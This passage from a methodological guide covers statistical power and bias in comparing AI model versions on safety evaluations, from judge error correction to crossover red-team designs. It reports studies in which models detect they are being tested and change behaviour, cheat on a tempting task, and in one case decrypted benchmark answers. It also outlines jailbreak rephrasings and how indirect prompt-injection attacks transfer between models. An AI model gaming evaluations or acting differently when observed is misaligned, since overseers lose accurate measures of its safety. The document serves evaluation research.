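DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent over all 12 wordings, and superficial rewording alone could move it by 20.1 points. GLM-5 looks less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first two rows and safer in the third. When Zhang resampled the 400 requests, the order of these two models depended on the wording in 83.6 percent of the samples, and the order of Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 67.9 percent. With 12 wordings, some reversal is likely whenever two models have similar rates. The safest and least safe models almost never changed places, but an evaluator who needs a power analysis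 is usually comparing two versions with similar rates.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, for which the measured rate differed by 39.6 points between wordings, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and none for harassment. An evaluator could reasonably analyse copyright separately. Zhang's study has no human labels either, so it doesn't show which wording is best. It also used only one response per request, and one of the six models was also the judge.

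Using several judges need not cost more than using one. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates a panel of judges so that each scores an equal share of the responses, which cancels the differences in their average strictness. On a test of conversation quality with five judge calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about which model was best in 51 percent of trials, and rotation reduced this to 20 percent. When comparing two versions, the evaluator should have the same judge score both responses to a prompt, so that the comparison remains paired. Rotation can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares, which only human labels would reveal.

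### Measuring the errors and correcting the rates

An evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them in five steps.

1. Remove anything that identifies the version, shuffle A's and B's responses together, and send them all to the same judge, or the same rotation of judges, with the same instructions.
2. Draw a random sample of responses from each version and have people label them without seeing the version or the judge's verdict.
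3. Calculate the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates separately for A and B.
4. Use these to correct each version's observed failure rate.
5. Include the uncertainty of the correction in the standard error, and in the power calculation before the study begins.

The separate estimates in step 3 are needed even when the judge's errors nearly all go in one direction. *SARSteer* (2025), which tested a way of making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, had people label 500 responses without telling them the model, the defence or the judge's verdict. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. *SARSteer* infers from this that its judge, if anything, understated the benefit of the defence. That follows only if the false-positive rate was the same with and without the defence. The judge flagged harmless responses because of their topic,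 so a defence that made the model's refusals briefer could also have reduced the false flags, in which case the judge would have overstated the benefit.

Fresh labels are needed even when a judge has published error rates. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit against 6,642 human-verified labels in which safety judges were substantially less accurate on material that differed from what they were built for.

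It is also impractical to test whether the judge's error rates are the same for both versions and skip the correction if they seem to be. In the running example, a difference between false-positive rates of 2 and 3.8 percent would hide the whole improvement. Detecting that difference takes about 1,360 hand-labelled safe responses per version, and with that many labels the evaluator could compare the versions without a judge.

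The oldest correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the equation for the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For A, this gives (0.0552 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88 = 4 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and give its variance. With n judged responses, and with m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe responses in the hand-labelled sample, it is

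[observed × (1 − observed) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ m₀ + p² × TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

A larger n shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited judged responses, the running example needs about 1,100 hand labels per version for 80 percent power, only slightly fewer than the 1,140 needed without a judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which a judge with estimated error rates gives more power than the hand labels alone. By that condition, the 90-and-2-percent judge increases power only if the failure rate is above about 2.9 percent, so it helps for version A but reduces power for version B.

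Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's average over all the responses and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the hand-labelled sample. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the basic method always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and that no method can improve on PPI++ for yes-or-no outcomes without further assumptions.

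Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this into a sample-size formula. When judged responses are plentiful,

hand labels per version = 7.85 × [pA × (1 − pA) × (1 − R²A) + pB × (1 − pB) × (1 − R²B)] ÷ (pA − pB)²

where R² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. It is 0.57 for A and 0.42 for B, which gives about 550 hand labels per version. With only 5,000 further judged responses per version, the number rises to about 610. So a judge that is right on nearly 98 percent of responses saves only about half of the hand labels. A paired design needs people to label both responses to about 450 shared prompts, or 900 labels in all, if the judge's errors on the two are independent. These are minimums, because 550 labels would include only about 11 of B's failures, and the normal approximation is less reliable with so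 few.

Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when failures are more or less common in the hand-labelled sample than in the test, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This matters to an evaluator who wants to reuse version A's hand labels for version B, but reusing them assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both versions, which is in doubt. If the evaluator hand-labels a fresh random sample from each version, the objection no longer applies and prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

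Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the hand labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, or about 30 percent when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence, with the largest gains when labels were few. The method introduces some bias, which is a bigger problem for a comparison than for a single rate because the bias may differ between A and B.

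### Checking the flagged responses by hand

A cheaper option is to have people check every response that the judge flags. This removes the false positives, so the running example needs about 1,270 prompts per version instead of 2,240. The judge would flag about 70 of A's responses and 48 of B's, so people would need to check only about 118.

Failures that the judge misses are still not counted, so the comparison remains biased if the judge misses a larger share of one version's failures. This bias is fairly small when failures are rare. If both versions fail on 4 percent of prompts and the judge catches 90 percent of A's failures but only 70 percent of B's, the checked rates are 3.6 and 2.8 percent, and B falsely appears 0.8 points better. A 20-point difference in false-positive rates would have created a gap of about 19 points.

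People should also label a random sample of the responses that the judge didn't flag, in case it missed some failures. This check only catches large problems. If they label 300 from one version and find no failures, up to 1 percent of that version's unflagged responses could still be unsafe, which is half the improvement the evaluator hopes to detect.

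## Which assumptions about human subjects fail when the subject is a model

Standard power analysis makes assumptions about how human subjects behave. Some of these hold better for models than for people, which makes an evaluator's work easier. Others fail in ways that a larger sample can't fix.

### Prompts take the place of participants

In a drug trial, researchers recruit a sample of patients to learn about all patients like them. The n in the sample-size formula is the number of patients, and the standard error measures how much the result would vary with a different sample of patients. A comparison of A and B has no sample of subjects, because the evaluator wants to know about these two particular models and tests both. Messing treats models as fixed in his statistical analysis because evaluators choose them on purpose, and he treats prompts as random draws.

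The prompts correspond to the participants in a human trial. Wang compares a test question to a subject whom researchers anywhere can test again. Unlike a person, a prompt doesn't age, drop out or get bored, so a paired design, which runs both model versions on the same prompts, resembles a trial in which every patient takes both drugs and the first has no lasting effect.

Runs of the same prompt are correlated, so they can't be counted as independent participants. With the running example's intraclass correlation of 0.5, 100 runs of each of 100 prompts provide only as much information as about 198 independent responses.

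What counts as a subject depends on the claim. If the developer wants to claim that B's new training method makes models safer in general, the subjects are trained models, and the study has only one per method. Training B again with a different random seed would probably give a somewhat different failure rate, and the developer couldn't learn how different by testing B on more prompts. To support the claim, the developer would have to train several models with each method.

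A psychologist can seldom afford enough participants for a trivial difference to become significant, but model runs are cheap enough to remove that limit. With a million prompts per version and failure rates near 3 percent, an evaluator has 80 percent power to detect a difference of 0.07 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the 2-point difference that justified the cost of moving to B. Two versions with different weights almost certainly differ by some tiny amount, so a large enough study will nearly always reject the hypothesis that they are equal. The evaluator should then look at where the confidence interval lies relative to the smallest difference of interest, and ignore whether it excludes zero.

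### Separate runs leave no memory

The formula for repeated runs assumes that the runs of a prompt are independent. People can't satisfy this assumption because, as Wang puts it, they "cannot completely forget their previous thoughts". Someone who answers the same question ten times will remember the earlier answers, learn, and tire.

A model's weights do not change while it responds, and each new call contains only the evaluator's text and any standing instructions. Separate runs therefore have no practice or fatigue effects, and averaging K runs divides the variance between runs by K.

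This works only if no call carries over context from an earlier one. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) measured how readily four chatbots side with the user. To prevent carryover, they sent each prompt to the developers' APIs as a separate one-turn request. In the consumer apps, they repeated each prompt three times, opening a new conversation each time.

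Responses stop being independent when a test program sends many prompts in one long conversation. The model's earlier refusals or lapses become part of the input for the next prompt, and the model tends to continue in the same way. The order of the prompts therefore starts to matter, and the responses in each conversation form a cluster. If 20 conversations contain 50 prompts each and outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 responses provide about as much information as 169 independent ones.

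Stored memory can link conversations that look separate. Some consumer apps save facts about the user and supply them to the model in later chats, so the evaluator has to switch this feature off or use new accounts. Some evaluation programs also save the model's responses to avoid paying for them twice. If such a program returns the saved response when the evaluator asks for another run, all K runs will be copies of the first, and the variance between runs will appear to be zero.

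An AI agent can also change its environment. If one run leaves notes in a shared folder, deletes a file or uses up an account's spending limit, the task is different on the next run. Restoring the same snapshot of the environment before each run prevents this, and A and B should work in separate copies. Testers can't restore the public web, however. For example, answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where an agent under test can find them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

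An adaptive attacker uses what it learned from earlier probes even if the model retains nothing between them, so Kaur counts an expert's hundred probes as one trial when each depends on the last. An independent replication has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. An evaluator can wipe an automated attacker's notes between campaigns but can't erase a person's memory.

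### The service may change during the study

A drug trial assumes that the pill stays the same from the first week to the last. An evaluator with a copy of a model's weights can guarantee that the model stays the same too. But most evaluators use the model through a provider's service, and the provider can change the system prompt, safety filters or request routing without changing the model's name.

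Whether a model is accessed through an app or an API can have a large effect on its behavior. Klem and Peters gave DeepSeek both sides of the same personal conflict, each told by the person involved. It sided with both tellers in 82.3 percent of cases through the API and 43 percent through the app. In most of their other comparisons, the app was more sycophantic. If an evaluator tested version A through one and version B through the other, the measured difference would reflect the access method as well as the models.

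Outputs vary even when the provider changes nothing. Providers process many users' requests together in batches. The batch size and the type of chip affect the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and rounding makes the totals differ in their last digits. When two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too. Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which this variation gave accuracy scores a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. That figure is for accuracy, not refusals.

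Variation that differs from run to run does little harm, because it is part of the variance between runs and shrinks with averaging. Variation that a whole session shares is much worse. Suppose the evaluator tests A on Monday and B on Thursday, and conditions on the day shift the failure rate up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In the unpaired design, the minimum detectable difference is then

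(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.058 ÷ n + 2 × 0.005²)

However large n becomes, the smallest detectable difference never falls below 2.0 points, which is the full improvement the evaluator hopes to detect. An evaluator who leaves out the second term, which does not shrink as n grows, will also get too many false positives. If both versions fail on 3 percent of prompts, the test will find a significant difference in 16 percent of studies with 1,140 prompts per version and in 53 percent of studies with 10,000. In Messing's simulations, ordinary confidence intervals also missed the true value more often as the number of items grew.

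The remedy is to interleave the versions in time. The evaluator sends each prompt to A and B within minutes of each other, randomizes which goes first, and spreads the prompts over the whole study period. A shift that affects both versions equally then cancels out of the difference in failure rates.

A change to only one version's service does not cancel out when the two versions are compared, so the evaluator should also test each version against itself by running the same prompts at the start and the end. With 1,140 prompts run once each time, this check has 80 percent power only for a shift of 1.6 points or more. Running each prompt five times at both the start and the end lowers that minimum to 0.7 points. Repeats work as well as new prompts here because the check concerns only this list of prompts.

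The evaluator can also use A's responses to check the analysis for mistakes. She repeatedly splits A's prompts at random into two halves and compares the responses to each half as if they came from different versions. About 5 percent of the splits should give a significant difference. A much higher share suggests that the standard error is too small, perhaps because someone counted repeated runs of a prompt as separate prompts.

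### Practice can happen through training

A person who takes a test twice may do better the second time because of practice. A model doesn't improve from one run to the next, but a new version can gain a similar advantage from training. This happens when the developer finds prompts on which version A fails, trains version B on these or similar ones, and then compares the two versions on the same set.

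Researchers who study people can balance out the effects of practice by giving half of them the tests in the opposite order. That is impossible here because the developer trained version B after testing version A, and shuffling the prompts doesn't undo that training.

Practice of this kind may produce a real improvement. When one of its models caused incidents during long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and built adversarial evaluations from the observed failures. It found that improving on these evaluations also led to safer behaviour in production. That is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the evaluations, which higher evaluation scores alone would not have been, because a model can raise its scores by learning the particular cases.

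Kaur calls the narrow kind of learning "behavioural safety", where the model refuses certain phrasings of a request, and contrasts it with "structural safety", where the model avoids the harm however the request is phrased. Published attacks get past refusals by putting the request in the past tense, another language, code or a role-play. Kaur also reports that success rates for known and novel attacks diverge once models do very well on a benchmark, but doesn't say by how much. So an evaluator has no standard figure to subtract from B's apparent improvement and has to test B on prompts it hasn't seen.

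Old prompts can favour B even if B never trained on them. Suppose the evaluator collects the prompts on which A failed in a single run. Some of these failures were bad luck. With A's failure rate of 4 percent and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, A's expected failure rate on a second run of those prompts is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 52 percent

If an evaluator selects prompts that A failed, and A fails only 52 percent of them when rerun, an exact copy of A would seem to have fixed nearly half of the failures. Rerunning A alongside B corrects this error but leaves a bias, because the evaluator chose the prompts for A's weaknesses and not B's. If B is as unsafe as A overall, and the two versions' failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.7 and equal variance, B will fail on about 38 percent of these prompts, compared with 52 percent for A.

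Fresh prompts solve both problems if the people writing them follow the original specification but don't see the old prompts or try the new ones on A first. The new prompts should come from new templates and not be paraphrases of known prompts. If the failure rates on them are still 4 and 2 percent, the comparison needs no more prompts than before.

Measuring how much of the improvement is confined to known prompts takes more. Suppose B halves the failure rate on known prompts and changes nothing on fresh ones. The quantity to estimate is the difference between the two improvements, whose variance is the sum of four variances:

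n = 7.85 × (0.058 + 0.0768) ÷ 0.02² = about 2,650

That means 2,650 known and 2,650 fresh prompts for each version, if the versions get separate prompts. An evaluator who only has to decide about the release can use the whole budget for fresh prompts.

Once the evaluator has sent fresh prompts to a hosted model, the provider has a copy and could train the next version on them. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep unpublished test sets under controlled access.

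### Models can recognise a test

People often behave differently when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (Abdelnabi and Salem) compares this to reasoning models that change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. In a randomised trial, both groups know equally well that they are in a trial, so the effect largely cancels in the comparison, but it doesn't cancel between model versions A and B if B is better at recognising tests.

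Newer models are usually better at telling evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three closed families. Google's models rose from 0.76 to 0.87, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83, and Anthropic's from 0.76 to 0.89, though Anthropic's lowest score belongs to Haiku, a smaller model than the others. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

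Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, but a model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted or act on it. Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

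The size matters because recognition alone can create the whole difference in the running example. If a version recognises a share r of the test prompts as tests, then

observed failure rate = (1 − r) × rate when unrecognised + r × rate when recognised

Suppose both versions fail on 5 percent of the prompts they take for real and 1 percent of those they recognise as tests. If version A recognises a quarter of the prompts and version B three quarters, the observed failure rates are 4 and 2 percent. A study with 1,140 prompts per version would report an improvement 80 percent of the time, although users would see none. If the versions recognised 35 and 43 percent of the prompts, as in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, the false improvement would be only 0.3 points. That is small compared with a 2-point gap, but it is almost a third of a 1-point non-inferiority margin.

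It is hard to predict even whether suspecting a test will make a model refuse more or less often. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran 55 harmful prompts 500 times each on the open model Qwen3-32B. The model refused 35 percent of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 43 percent when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 80 percent when it suspected a test of its safety. These gaps may overstate the effect of awareness, because the study used the prompts that aroused the most suspicion, and the model may tend to refuse such prompts anyway. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into reasoning that had contained none. The model complied 21.9 percentage points more often after a sentence about its ability to follow complex instructions than after one about its ability to refuse, so what it believes the test is for has an effect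 of its own.

Agents can also do worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its correct purpose and telling them an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a model might behave worse because it may comply more readily with a harmful request if no real consequences seem likely.

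Two successive versions of a model can react very differently to the same cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports what it calls a very tentative experiment, which gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent. With one added line describing the task as part of a benchmark, the rates were 53 and 7 percent. The line doubled the gap between the versions from 23 to 46 points, so testing only one form of the prompt would have given a poor estimate of the gap under the other.

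An evaluator can't correct for a model's recognition of tests by counting how often each version mentions being tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when the setting resembled an evaluation (*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*). After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the difference in style between test and deployment settings was still 7 points in one model and 65 in another. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help either. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, all the prompts together can reveal only that policy.

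Prompts that resemble real use are a better remedy. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) took about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. It reports that, for three of the models, the resulting failure rates were on average within a factor of about three of the production rates. That is a rough guide for comparing versions whose rates differ by a factor of two, although errors that change both rates by the same factor will cancel in the ratio. Within a category of failure, the models' ranking correlated moderately with their ranking in production (0.57 on average). The errors were about 37 times as large for the failures most closely tied to agents' work.

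Realistic prompts also require a larger study, because ordinary conversations seldom produce failures. If A fails in 0.1 percent of them, detecting a halving takes about 47,000 conversations per version. One compromise is to keep the adversarial test as the main comparison and run a smaller set of realistic prompts on both versions to check whether B's advantage shrinks when the test is harder to recognise. Because this set is small, it can detect only a large loss of that advantage.

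| Assumption about people | Role in the power calculation | Does it hold for a model? | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects are a sample from a population | Sets n | No, the two versions are fixed | Count independent prompts |
| Subjects remember earlier trials | Adds order effects and correlation | Not between fresh calls | Reset conversations, memory and environments |
| The treatment stays the same | Leaves only chance variation to average out | Not always for hosted models | Interleave the versions and retest each against itself |
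| Changing the order balances practice | Keeps practice out of the difference | Not for practice through training | Use unseen prompts |
| Both groups react equally to being observed | Lets the reaction cancel | Not if B recognises tests more often | Add realistic prompts |

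## Designing red-team trials so that order and practice do not bias the comparison

Red-teamers learn and tire as they work, so the order in which they attack two versions can create a false difference between the versions or hide a real one. The examples below assume that red-teamers succeed in 20 percent of their attempts against version A. This is well above the 4 percent failure rate on fixed prompts because red-teamers adapt their attacks to the responses they see.

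### When everyone attacks A first

Suppose that A and B are equally safe, that every red-teamer attacks A and then B, and that practice on A raises the log-odds of a successful attack (the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures) by 0.4. This multiplies the odds by 1.49, from 0.25 to 0.37. The success rate is then 20 percent against A and 27 percent against B, so B looks less safe than A.

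With 500 attempts per version, and treating the attempts as independent for now, the 7.2-point gap is 2.7 standard errors. The usual test gives a significant result in about 76 percent of such studies instead of 5 percent. Doubling the number of attempts raises the false-alarm rate to 97 percent, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias.

Fatigue can hide a real worsening in the same way. If fresh red-teamers would succeed 27 percent of the time against B, but tiredness lowers their log-odds by 0.4, they will succeed 20 percent of the time, the same as against A. The study will then report a difference only 5 percent of the time. Practice can also hide an improvement, making a version B that fresh red-teamers would break in only 14 percent of attempts look as weak as A.

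In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied red-teaming tools in a fixed order. Eleven practitioners attacked a model by hand for about 10 minutes, then with an existing tool for 10 minutes, and finally with a new tool for 30 minutes. The researchers chose this order because each session built on the one before. But as they acknowledge, the earlier sessions may have made participants more fluent by the time they reached the new tool, and the study can't separate the effects of practice and fatigue. The unequal session lengths also confound the comparison. A developer who has the same people attack each release in turn will have the same problem with order when comparing versions.

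Practice and fatigue can both appear within a single session. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, gave 20 graduates of regional Korean universities 45 minutes each to draw out stereotypes about their own group. Most struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success. They also rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, and their distress rose significantly. A less personal subject would probably cause less distress. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether practice or fatigue will have the stronger effect, so the design has to account for both.

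### How a crossover cancels practice

In a crossover design, half of the red-teamers attack A and then B, and the other half attack B and then A. Chance decides who goes into which group. Let a and b be the success rates of fresh red-teamers against A and B, and let s be the change from the first period to the second that affects everyone, whether from practice or fatigue. Carryover is any further effect of the version attacked first. Call it cA for people who began with A and cB for people who began with B. The four average success rates are then:

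| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1, A then B** | a | b + s + cA |
| **Group 2, B then A** | b | a + s + cB |

Subtracting each group's result against A from its result against B gives

Group 1: (b − a) + s + cA

Group 2: (b − a) − s − cB

and the average of the two is

crossover estimate = (b − a) + (cA − cB) ÷ 2

The shared effect s cancels, and so does any difference in skill between the groups, because a more skilled group does better in both of its periods. In the example with two equally safe versions, B looks 7.2 points worse in Group 1 and 7.2 points better in Group 2, so the average difference is zero.

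Both groups have to count equally, even if they differ in size. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* defines the standard estimate as the unweighted average of the two groups' differences. If 12 people began with A and 8 with B, and the evaluator averaged all 20 differences, a fifth of the practice effect, or 1.4 points, would remain in the estimate.

The effect of practice cancels exactly only on a scale where it adds the same amount for both versions. If fresh red-teamers succeed 20 percent of the time against A and 10 percent against B, and practice adds 0.4 to the log-odds of success against each, the rates rise to 27.2 and 14.2 percent. A crossover analysed in percentage points would give a gap of 11.5 points, midway between the 10-point gap for fresh red-teamers and the 13-point gap for practised ones. That average is reasonable to report,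 but in an analysis of log-odds the gap would be the same for both groups.

### Unequal carryover

Carryover does not bias the comparison if it is equal in both directions. Otherwise, the bias is half the difference between the two carryovers. *A Comparison of Four Methods for the Analysis of N-of-1 Trials* reports the same halving in simulated single-patient trials, where a 20 percent carryover biased the simplest estimates by 10 percent.

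Carryover may well be unequal when one version is safer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took successful attacks from a public competition and reran them on other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

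If two versions of one model behave similarly, red-teamers who start with a safer B will learn more that helps them against A than those who start with A will learn that helps them against B. Suppose the carryover is 6 points for the group that starts with B and 2 points for the group that starts with A. The bias in b − a is then (2 − 6) ÷ 2 = −2 points, which makes B look safer than it is. The bias could also run the other way, because a red-teamer who never breaks B may learn little that helps against A. Two versions from one developer may also differ less than Opus and Qwen do.

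With the formula, we can at least calculate how much carryover would explain a result. Carryover would account for all of an observed 10-point improvement only if the two carryovers differed by 20 points.

### Why testing for carryover first is unsound

Stephen Senn, who wrote a textbook on crossover trials, considers the two-stage procedure for handling carryover completely unacceptable. Medical statisticians used this procedure for years. They tested for carryover and, if the test found any, kept only the data from the first period, which carryover can't have affected.

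The carryover test compares the two groups' average results over both periods. Everyone has attacked both versions and worked in both periods, so apart from chance in the attempts, the averages can differ only because of carryover or because one group is more skilled. If the better red-teamers happen to begin with A, the test may signal carryover where there is none. The evaluator then discards the second period and compares Group 1's attacks on A with Group 2's attacks on B. The difference in skill distorts this comparison most, whereas the full crossover estimate would have removed that difference.

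Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, simulated 1,000 crossover trials of 24 patients each, with no carryover and no difference between the treatments. The ordinary crossover test gave 50 false alarms, the intended 5 percent. The two-stage procedure, which tests for carryover and switches to the supposedly safer first-period data if that test is significant, gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and the first-period comparison was also significant in 48 of those, a false-alarm rate close to one half.

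The carryover test is also too weak for a nonsignificant result to be very reassuring. It compares the groups' averages over both periods, and the difference between them is (cA − cB) ÷ 2, which is also the bias in the crossover estimate. With 20 people making 20 attempts each, and the differences in skill assumed below, this difference has a standard error of about 6.6 points. Even at the lenient 10 percent significance level usually used, the test has 80 percent power only if the bias is at least 16 points. A bias half that size could ruin the comparison and would usually go undetected.

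Peter Freeman exposed these flaws in 1989, but Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, notes that the procedure still appears more than 30 years later. In *Is the ‘simple carry‐over’ model useful?*, Senn argues that more elaborate models of carryover don't guarantee protection either, and that the most defensible assumption is that no important carryover took place. Researchers who can't defend that assumption shouldn't expect a model to correct for carryover.

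Drug trials guard against carryover with a washout, a pause long enough for the first drug to leave the body. Senn, in *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, calls an adequate washout the only defence. *Carry-over in cross-over trials in bioequivalence* presents data from two large series of drug studies, which indicate that carryover is absent or rare in bioequivalence trials. Red-team trials have no equivalent of a washout, because rest removes fatigue but doesn't make red-teamers forget an attack that worked.

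In red-teaming, carryover can be larger than the difference between two versions, because testers carry over knowledge and can reuse an attack they have discovered. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, one family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Andy Grieve, commenting on Senn's post, considers it extremely unlikely that carryover is larger than the treatment effect. That makes sense in medicine, where carryover is what remains of a drug's effect, but not in red-teaming.

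### Counting people and campaigns

The first example assumed 500 independent attempts per version, but in a real campaign each attempt depends on the last. If a red-teamer finds a weakness on the third attempt and uses it another 17 times, the 18 successful attempts all come from one weakness. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial.

The safest analysis reduces each person's results to one number, such as the difference between her success rates against A and B, and then treats each person as one observation. This works however strongly a person's attempts depend on each other. But it assumes that people work separately, so they shouldn't share discoveries until the trial is over.

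To plan the trial, the evaluator can use the design effect from the earlier section on repeated runs, treating each person as a group. Suppose 20 people make 20 attempts each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.1. If the average success rate is 20 percent, people's true success rates have a standard deviation of 12.6 points, so some people succeed 10 percent of the time and others 30 percent. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 400 attempts give about as much information as 138 independent ones. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, they would give only as much as about 60.

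Treating attempts by the same person as independent produces false alarms even when order is not a problem. If 10 people attack A, another 10 attack B, and the evaluator analyses all 400 attempts this way, two equally safe versions will appear significantly different in about 25 percent of studies.

Red-teamers can differ widely in skill and effort. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. About 50 people produced about 80 percent of the attacks, and some were much more effective than others. If the intraclass correlation within workers were 0.1, a dataset this uneven would estimate the overall success rate no more precisely than about 760 independent attacks.

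Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. Their main results held in a statistical model that accounted for each worker's average skill, but it had no term for order. Two of the four types of language model relied on data from attacks on an earlier type, so returning workers probably had more practice by the time they attacked the later ones. Practice would make the later models look less safe, so it can't explain why models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, though fatigue might contribute.

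### What a within-person comparison depends on

A crossover removes differences in general skill from the comparison, but people can also differ in how much better they do against one version than the other. One red-teamer's favourite approach may work on A but fail completely on B, while another's works equally well on both. The statistical model of Ganguli and colleagues also leaves out this kind of difference, because it gives each person a single skill level for all models.

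With N people who each make m attempts against each version, the variance of the crossover estimate is

[τ² + (σ²A + σ²B) ÷ m] ÷ N

where τ² is the variance between people in the true gap between their two success rates, and σ²A and σ²B are the variances between attempts by the same person. This is Miller's formula for repeated runs, with people in place of prompts, so extra attempts never reduce τ².

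Suppose B halves the success rate from 20 to 10 percent and the intraclass correlation is 0.1 for both versions. Then σ²A is 0.144 and σ²B is 0.081. If people's success rates against A and B have a correlation of 0.8, τ² is 0.0058, so the gap has a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across people. The table shows how many people the evaluator needs for 80 percent power if each person makes 20 attempts in total.

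| Design | Correlation between success against A and B | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, 20 attempts at one version | Not relevant | 58 |
| Crossover, 10 attempts at each version | 0 | 38 |
| Crossover, 10 attempts at each version | 0.5 | 28 |
| Crossover, 10 attempts at each version | 0.8 | 23 |
| Crossover, 10 attempts at each version | 1 | 19 |

The crossover needs fewer people even when the correlation is zero, because everyone contributes to both averages. The numbers come from the normal approximation, and correcting for the small groups adds about two people to each row. They assume that attempts by the same person have only this constant correlation. If people reuse each success many times, the intraclass correlation will be higher and the evaluator will need more people.

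According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial in medicine can in theory match the precision of separate groups with half the participants, and usually needs even fewer because results vary less within a person than between people. The size of this saving in a red-team trial depends on the correlation between red-teamers' success against A and their success against B. A pilot with a handful of people will estimate this correlation poorly, so it makes sense to assume 0.5 unless there is good evidence that it is higher.

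### Separate groups, crossover or interleaving

A third option is to interleave the versions. A program presents A or B for each new attempt, in random order and without naming the version. If it randomises in small blocks with as many attempts at A as at B, both versions get an equal share of early and late attempts.

| Design | Practice and fatigue | Carryover | People needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
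| Everyone attacks A, then B | Fully confounded with the version | Fully confounded with the version | No number is enough |
| Separate groups | Equal on average in both groups | None | 58 |
| Crossover | A shared effect cancels | Half the difference remains | 23 |
| Blinded interleaving | Spread evenly over both versions | Flows constantly in both directions | 23 |

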